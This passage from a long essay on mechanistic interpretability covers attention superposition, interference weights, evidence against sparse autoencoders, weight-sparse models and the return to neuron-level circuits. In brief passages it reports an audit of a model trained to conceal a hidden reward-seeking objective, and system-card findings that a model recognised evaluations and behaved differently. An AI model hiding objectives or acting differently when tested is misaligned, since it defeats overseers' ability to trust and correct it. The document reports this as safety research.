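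The method also showed that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they clashed. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn the answer from yes to no. Surprisingly, the model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question.

Missing features were an obstacle here too. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that the heads attended to 1945 because of "correct answer" features there. They could not determine how the model had computed those features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

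The evidence is divided on whether behaviours are spread over heads, and none of the above settles the question. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". They trained a kind of transcoder for attention layers, in which each of 100,000 features could use any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. In another experiment, a dictionary trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries, which suggests that attention features also extend across layers.

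In May 2026, some of the same researchers were more cautious. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspected that behaviours are spread over heads, but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also found a head with several unrelated functions. The head helps measure the length of a line of text, joins the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". It attends strongly between the two tokens of a year only for the years 1000 to 1986.

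A head like this need not involve superposition. It can write the output of each job in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them. Several heads in a layer doing the same job could also explain the result of the 2025 single-head experiment, because a feature restricted to one of them would fit badly even if no head mixed unrelated things. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the Aunt Sally answer, and suspected that later heads compensate when one stops attending.

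Luger and colleagues add a difficulty that is not on Olah's list. One head had seemed to be for answering multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples contained one. It seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant, such as an answer, a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that this is a single behaviour that uses many directions at once. If so, even the correct unit might be too complicated to describe in a phrase.

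Other groups are working on the same layers. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents Fudan University's version of attribution graphs, which has nodes for attention and is available for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Attention superposition still stands as an obstacle, but this is the least firm of the five verdicts, because researchers can now explain many individual attention scores without resolving it and it may turn out to be mere redundancy.

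### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make a model's weights readable. The pentagon network's only task is to copy each of its five features to that feature's own output, yet feature A also has a weight of −1.171 to feature C's output because their directions overlap. This connection does not help with the task, but someone who read the weights as a circuit would conclude that A strongly suppresses C.

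Interference weights arise whenever features interact through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, such as the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained pairs of toy models from different random starting points and compared their weights. The useful weights agreed across the two models, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic toy model, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not remove the problem.

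They described interference weights as possibly "the fundamental bottleneck" for understanding a model's circuits in general rather than on one prompt. The team had chosen attribution graphs mainly to avoid these spurious connections, most of which never appear because a graph contains only features active on its prompt. Finding more of the missing features makes interference harder to deal with, because the number of feature pairs grows much faster than the number of features. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 900 trillion pairs, and one of a billion features would have about a thousand times as many.

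One cheap filter multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. For a weight V_ij between an earlier feature i and a later feature j, Ameisen and colleagues used

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where E is an average over a large amount of text. Connections between features that never occur together drop to zero, and many more of the strongest remaining ones made sense. But the filter also discards real connections. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that features for familiar names suppress. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, and the filter removes a weight that matters a great deal.

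*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found such weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs produced about 331 million weights. In the chemical name ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces, it correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. That weight can only make the model's predictions worse, but other parts of the model outweigh it here.

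The researchers scored weights by how much they change the output, and removed the least influential first. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, too many for a small, readable circuit. In a random sample of weights, nearly half helped the model at least slightly. The researchers estimated that preserving 90% of the weights' total benefit would take about 2.4% of them, which is still nearly three times as many as the model had parameters.

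The researchers concluded that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding a model's circuits as a whole. The 2024 warning was right that interference weights would be a problem, but what remained after identifying them was harder to interpret than it had suggested. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for this model, and that better units would leave fewer weights to explain.

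Another response is to train models in which most weights are zero from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this produces unusually understandable circuits. However, sparser weights made the models less capable, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remained difficult. Interference weights are still an obstacle to describing a whole model, and the evidence for this is stronger now that researchers have measured them in a real transformer. Attribution graphs mostly bypass these weights when explaining a single prompt.

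### Zooming out

The last obstacle is combining many small explanations into a picture of the whole model. Even for a single short prompt, an attribution graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, to different sizes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining nodes account for.

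| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves out a large part of the computation. The researchers merged related features by hand into larger nodes, because no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Feature splitting also increased as the dictionary grew, so filling in missing features can make the larger structure of the computation harder to see.

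Labels can also introduce errors. The researchers checked their descriptions of arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found many mistakes. For example, they had mislabeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as simply "the sum ends in 5". No such complete check exists for features about, say, refusing requests, so a summary built from those labels could be wrong without anyone noticing.

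Work from 2026 offers ways to look at larger units. In its June update, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, which use the average over a whole turn of a conversation instead of single tokens. In the May update, Anthropic researchers reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether strengthening the feature will change the model's behaviour. Both help researchers sort through features, but neither explains a whole model.

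The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to a claim about overall organisation. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If this holds up, researchers could learn a lot about the model's deliberate reasoning by reading only the small set, which would avoid the obstacle for some purposes. The automatic processing would still need explaining, and dangerous behaviour might originate there.

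The problem of zooming out is clearly still unsolved, since nobody claims to have an overall account of a large model. It is much less clear how hard the problem is, because most of the effort so far has gone into the other four obstacles.

### What the list took for granted

Olah described the hurdles as ones researchers would meet when they extract features with a learned dictionary and then work out how the features connect. Some researchers have since moved away from this approach. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from ordinary MLP neurons and found that these neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) start from the model's weights instead of its activations.

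The choice of units affects which obstacles arise. A model has a known number of neurons, so researchers who work with neurons don't have to worry about missing some, although a neuron may still have meanings that nobody has noticed. Interference is harder to avoid. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between parameter components, because these also have to pass information through the residual stream.

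## 2024 to 2026: Evidence against sparse autoencoders and the alternatives

Researchers moved away from learned dictionaries largely because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had failed tests. When Olah called superposition primarily an engineering problem in October 2023, he assumed that an SAE with enough data and computing power would find the features a model actually uses. From late 2024, researchers tested that assumption on cases where they knew what the answer should be, and compared SAEs with methods that did the same jobs using less computing power.

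### A feature for S that ignores "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. It studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". The feature activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe detected the initial S in the model's activations.

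The sparsity penalty explains the gap. Suppose that u is the direction for "starts with S" and v is the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation is u + v for "short" and u for other S words. Since "short" always starts with S, v never occurs without u. Two dictionaries can rebuild all of these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary entries | Other S words | "short" | Penalty for "short" |
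|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | u = 1 | u = 1 and v = 1 | 2 |
| u and (u + v)/√2 | u = 1 | (u + v)/√2 = 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training reduces the penalty, so the SAE learns a "short" feature that includes the S and stops using the S feature on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they proved that it lowers the loss when one feature implies another. They also trained an SAE on four artificial features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. The features were at right angles, so there was no superposition to undo, which made this a much easier problem than the one researchers wanted SAEs to solve.

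In Gemma, a feature for the word "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Its direction aligned with the probe only about a fifth as well as the main S feature's did, but it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the main S feature normally did, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. Switching it off had little effect if the researchers had already removed the part of its direction that matched the probe.

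Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so using a bigger dictionary does not fix it. This is also a problem for using SAE features as alarms, because a deception feature could similarly fail to activate on some instances of deception. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the feature would not see those failures.

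### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

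Only 42% of the features in a 32,768-feature dictionary on the smaller model were shared between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one run's dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features may still be real. If a model has far more features than a dictionary can hold, each run may find a different sample of them. In support of this, the features that activated most rarely tended to be unshared, and many of them had good explanations. It is harder to explain this way why larger dictionaries overlapped less, since larger samples from a fixed list should overlap more. Perhaps larger dictionaries reach further into the rare features. Longer training increased the overlap, and the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty produced more overlap than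 keeping only the k largest activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that an SAE can behave well without having reproducible features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes to test whether any size gives a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there.

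In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768 features. One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was particularly bad at reconstructing inputs on which these unmatched features were active. So small dictionaries miss some features, as Olah's estimate of missing features suggests.

Larger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that their features could be broken down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts,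 GPT-4o-mini picked out that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is Bushnaq's 2023 giraffe objection, now with evidence from a real model. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary needs only six features to represent these, but one with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so that each coloured shape activates one feature instead of two.

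The evidence isn't conclusive, though. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may well contain something that its parts leave out. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so the parts it finds aren't guaranteed to be the ones the model uses. But the experiments do show, at least for the two models tested, that researchers can't find the true list simply by enlarging the dictionary.

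### High scores with little learning

SAEs trained on randomized models could also get the kind of automated scores that had made SAEs look good. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the results. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature.

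In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Several reconstruction measures were similar too. The method can give low scores, since scores dropped to about chance when the model received fresh noise each time a word appeared. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives real text and processes the same word the same way each time, so a feature for one word is easy to find and explain.

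Trained and random models did differ in how many different words activated a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models most still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues originally titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but in the new title they blame the scores rather than the SAEs. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, which is the fairer reading of the data.

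Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed every feature's direction at its random starting value, and in another they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature activates. In a third, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. These handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on Gemma and Llama models:

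| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is a strong alignment, so some of these SAEs may have learned quite a lot. Even so, if they score about the same as normal SAEs on a benchmark, a good score on it doesn't show that the normal ones found the model's features.

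Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where Conjecture's SAE had recovered nearly all the true directions in 2022. Conjecture's test had twice as many features as dimensions, while the new one had 32 times as many, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four modern SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the k largest activations, found 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, it found 43% and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

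The test is hard. By the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k), with the unknown constant set to 1, storing these features takes about 101 dimensions, so 100 is borderline. But one design succeeded in the easier case, which proves that the directions could be found there. The other designs explained much of the variance without finding them, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a design has found the right features.

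### Against simpler tools

A dictionary could be useful even if its features didn't match the model's units. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to write about it. For each of four points in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from the labels that an automated pipeline had given to Gemma Scope features. A language model then wrote examples with and without each concept.

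The simplest competing method was difference in means. It averages the activations on 72 examples that contain the concept, subtracts the average on 72 that don't, and uses the difference as a direction. Detection was scored by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random example with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score drops sharply if any one rating is low.

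| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAE features did much worse than a method that takes a few lines of code. For detection, they even did worse than a classifier that used only word counts and nothing from the model. The last row suggests that bad labels caused most of the detection failure, because choosing the feature from examples raised the score to nearly the level of the other methods. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, however, and it gives up the main attraction of an SAE, which is not needing labelled examples.

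Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended the use of SAEs for steering. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. In several forums, these features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. This corrects the earlier criticism by showing that some SAE features have the effects their labels imply. But the study selected the best-matching features, while a user usually starts from a concept, which the dictionary may not contain. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

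*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of detection, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline had run on the front page. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has ordinary probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, once with SAE probes available and once without.

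With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was scarce or unbalanced, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise. They found no average improvement with training sets as small as two examples or with up to 95% of examples in one class. SAE probes also did worse than ordinary ones when some labels were wrong, and often when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as when they were in another language.

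Earlier reports of success with SAEs may have relied on weak baselines. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, recall being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The test bears on the 2023 debate, in which Marks had argued that labelled examples cannot always separate the intended concept from others that happen to coincide with it. A dictionary should be most useful in that situation, when the new cases differ from the training data.

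The team trained on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The training set also included harmless prompts made from harmful-looking text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used different sources, different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful-looking text harmless.

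An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes using about 20 features did, but they got noticeably worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information, since a linear probe using only their reconstructions scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one using the original activations.

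Smith and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the bad result. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. Or the concepts may exist and the SAE may have missed them. They could not tell which, and noted that one bad result may only mean a badly chosen task. They were more worried by the results as a whole, including those of Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they outperform other methods.

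The team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They did not call SAEs useless, and they were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small one has to work by itself, and which had reduced absorption. But in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test a year later, the Matryoshka design was one of the three that found 7–9% of the features.

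### Finding what nobody thought to look for

All of these comparisons start from a concept someone has already named. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of SAEs, argues that this is the wrong use for them, because a supervised method can target a known concept directly. It argues that SAEs are better suited to tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding out which unexpected property of a text biases a model's answers.

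Smith and colleagues found an example of this in their own project. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. The team cleaned up the data, which presumably helped the linear probe that then beat the SAE. Without the SAE, they might never have noticed the problem, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the text that most activated an ordinary probe.

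The best-known case is an exercise Anthropic described in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded using a mixture of SAEs, behavioural tests and searches through the training data, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

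This task is closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability than detecting front-page headlines is. But the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the SAEs added. No team had to do the same job with a method of reading activations that takes less compute.

Developers also used SAEs in safety assessments of commercial models. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic compared how strongly features activated on tests of misbehaviour early and late in training. Features for fake or suspicious situations activated more strongly late in training, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised such tests. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers thus used SAE features to find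 a possible problem and an intervention to check it. This procedure can work even if the SAE misses some features and splits others arbitrarily, as long as nobody takes the absence of a warning as proof of safety.

### What people concluded

SAEs have not produced the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted in 2022. They have removed part of the obstacle, since they separate many things that neurons mix, and they partly bypass the rest when used to generate hypotheses. But superposition remains an obstacle for anyone who needs the full list, and the reasons are not only engineering ones. Absorption gets worse with scale, and nobody knows what dictionary size would be correct.

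The researchers and their critics disagreed about how far the lesson extends. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott applied it to all of mechanistic interpretability. They compared neural networks to other complex systems, such as weather and brains, whose behaviour people can't usefully explain part by part. They also doubted that anyone could compress a huge model into an explanation short enough for a human to follow. They recommended a top-down approach that starts with representations of high-level concepts spread over many neurons.

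The success of linear probes fits that recommendation quite well, since a probe for harmful intent is that kind of representation. It gives less support to the wider argument. The tests of 2024 and 2025 show that one method doesn't find a model's parts reliably, but they provide little evidence about whether the parts exist. The claim about compression remains as hard to assess as Yampolskiy's version of it.

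Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a narrower conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. They had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now proposed to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a task whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. This approach would have exposed the weaknesses of SAEs much earlier. It also changes the goal from writing the network's pseudocode to building good alarms and diagnostic tools, so its successes can't count as solutions to the problem of 2022.

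Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the SAE for GPT-4, defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that an explanation of why a model behaves as it does should hold up better in new situations than a technique that merely works on today's tests. He also thought researchers could measure progress in ambitious work by whether they could find simpler circuits that still faithfully account for the model's behaviour. His main evidence was a project that did not use dictionaries.

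### Training models with sparse weights

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, returned to the idea of building models that are easier to read. Earlier attempts, such as SoLU, had changed the activations and left many neurons polysemantic. The new models have nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. A neuron that mixes many features would need more connections than that.

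To measure the effect, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given simple task. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed. This showed that the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient. A circuit that is only sufficient might be one of several ways the model could reach the same answer.

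The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. A weight that makes sense in one task can do something different in other circuits, so finding a small circuit doesn't establish what its weights mean in general. In weight-sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, a far higher share than in the ordinary models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70M. This is close to the original aim of *Zoom In* (2020), which was obstructed by the cat-and-car neuron because one weight could then represent 25 possible connections.

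The obvious weakness of this approach is that companies don't build their models with sparse weights, which make a model less capable for its size. OpenAI tried to get around this with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the layers of an ordinary model and those of a sparse one. The sparse model is trained so that a computation can switch back and forth between the two models and still predict text well. A researcher could then study a circuit in the sparse model, change it, and test the corresponding change in the ordinary one. The bridges link the two models' representations but don't guarantee that the ordinary model computes its answer by the same steps.

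### Decomposing the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights of a trained model. VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for simpler vectors that add up to it, each needed on only a few inputs. Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs in 2022, also helped develop VPD.

The six-neuron network for absolute values is small enough to decompose by hand. Its weight vector can be split into six components, each containing the weights into and out of one neuron. On the inputs 0.5, 0 and −0.8, only the components for the first and last neurons matter. The other four can be removed in any combination without changing the output. If a network mixed features within its neurons, the right components would not correspond to individual neurons, and the method would have to find them by training.

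The components must sum to the model's actual weights, so they leave no unexplained remainder like an SAE's reconstruction error. They also describe what the network does, while an SAE describes activations and may pick up patterns that come from the text rather than the network.

The difficult part is deciding which components an input needs. A second network predicts this, and the researchers check its predictions by ablation. The earlier method, SPD, switched off supposedly unneeded components at random, which can fail to expose wrong predictions. Suppose 100 such components each push an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing a random selection typically changes the output by about 0.05, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 50 that push upwards changes it by 0.5. VPD therefore searches for the most damaging combination, and it adds a penalty intended to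 keep the computation simple.

Researchers had mostly tried the earlier methods on toy models, though one study had applied SPD to parts of a larger model. VPD extends the approach to language models trained on natural text. Its adversarial check is stricter than replacing activations with a reconstruction and measuring the loss. By that older test, dictionaries had appeared 79% or 94.5% complete in 2023. But the adversarial check only establishes which components are necessary for a given input. Researchers still have to work out what each component does and whether a second run from a different random start would find the same components.

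## 2025 to 2026: The return to neurons and the dispute over superposition

People who train dictionaries or decompose weights assume that a model's own neurons are the wrong units to interpret. From late 2025, several groups tested this assumption with better tools and found neurons more useful than they had expected after five years of research. Some also argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons had been hard to interpret. The evidence that neurons are useful is much stronger than the evidence against superposition.

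### A hundred neurons for "is" or "are"

In November 2025, researchers at Transluce showed that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be small and still account for what a model does. Arora and colleagues, also at Transluce, set out the evidence in a paper in January 2026.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Other sentences were harder, such as "The athlete that the managers", where the verb has to agree with the nearer noun. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs. They took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. First they set all the other MLP neurons to their average activations, which should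 preserve the difference if the circuit is sufficient. Then they set the circuit's own neurons to their averages, which should remove the difference if the rest of the model can't produce it alone. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave a nearly perfect result on both tests. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

Earlier neuron circuits had looked much larger, partly because comparisons with SAEs had counted the coordinates of each MLP layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. An MLP layer multiplies those activations by a matrix to get the output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The vector's coordinates are no more meaningful than any other coordinates of the stream, and one neuron can write to all of them, so a computation that needs a single neuron may seem to need thousands of coordinates. Counting activations made the circuits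 about 100 times smaller.

The scoring method accounted for the rest. Integrated Gradients, the usual choice, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and adds up the effects on the verb. With ten steps, the result is only an estimate, and it is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on that input.

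The activation function SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Suppose it receives 2, made up of 3 from one source and −1 from another. The multiplier at 2 is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. RelP fixes the multiplier at 0.88 and credits the two sources with 2.64 and −0.88, which add up to 1.76. The linear version is only for choosing the neurons, and the final tests use the original model.

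The same approach worked on questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer. Anthropic had studied this behaviour with cross-layer transcoders, which need error nodes because they only approximate the model. The neuron version needs none because neurons are part of the model itself.

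These results concern the size of circuits, and a small circuit could still consist of neurons that each have several meanings. The comparison used also makes circuits small, because "The parent" and "The parents" are nearly identical and any processing the two share cancels out. A hundred neurons are enough to choose between two forms of a verb, but far more take part in predicting that a verb comes next.

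### The car circuit, reread

The car circuit in *Zoom In* was the original example of superposition in a real network. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the example. On the original reading, the network saved neurons by storing its car signal among dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of dog neurons. If he is right, the network wasn't storing anything there, and the main claim of the original reading is false. He also says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published one.

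In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a journalist's account of the essay, 高 (2026) reports that Cammarata's team had AI agents trace the circuit containing the "dog" neurons and cut connections in it. The team concluded that these neurons seem to respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Their signal then goes to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because the training set contains many more dogs than cars, so activation maximization tends to produce images of dogs.

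The team also re-examined the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. An unrestricted search for a strongly activating image can give misleading results by adding whiskers or fur, so the researchers kept the search close to the way real images activate the neuron. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation most. Fox faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat raised the activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes.

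In 2020, Olah and colleagues considered and rejected the idea that the neuron responds to a property cats and cars share. The new label, "V shape", has an advantage over "cats or cars" because it also covers flames and sprays of water. But it has to fit cat legs too, since the neuron responded to them in 2020. One could test the label by comparing the neuron's responses to pictures of V shapes without cats or cars and pictures of cats and cars without a V.

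If the new reading holds, researchers have reinterpreted this obstacle in the strict sense, since the mixture they wanted to remove was never there. The new reading would also remove the best-known evidence for superposition in an image network, but the toy models of 2022 did not depend on that evidence.

### A cleaner InceptionV1 of the same size

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The small ones used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

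This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the original mess, because a network with the same number of neurons and the same pictures would have had the same shortage. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse.

Another experiment is less telling. According to 高, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but broad. One responded to curves and rings, in place of ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, which should have made the ten neurons respond to unrelated things. But the 2022 theory predicts superposition only for sparse features, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so merging similar curves is compatible with the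 theory. McGrath had also found a merged solution for dense features in the smallest toy model. A better test would shrink a layer that represents rare features.

Image classifiers are also the easy case, because language models have more concepts to represent and many of them are extremely rare.

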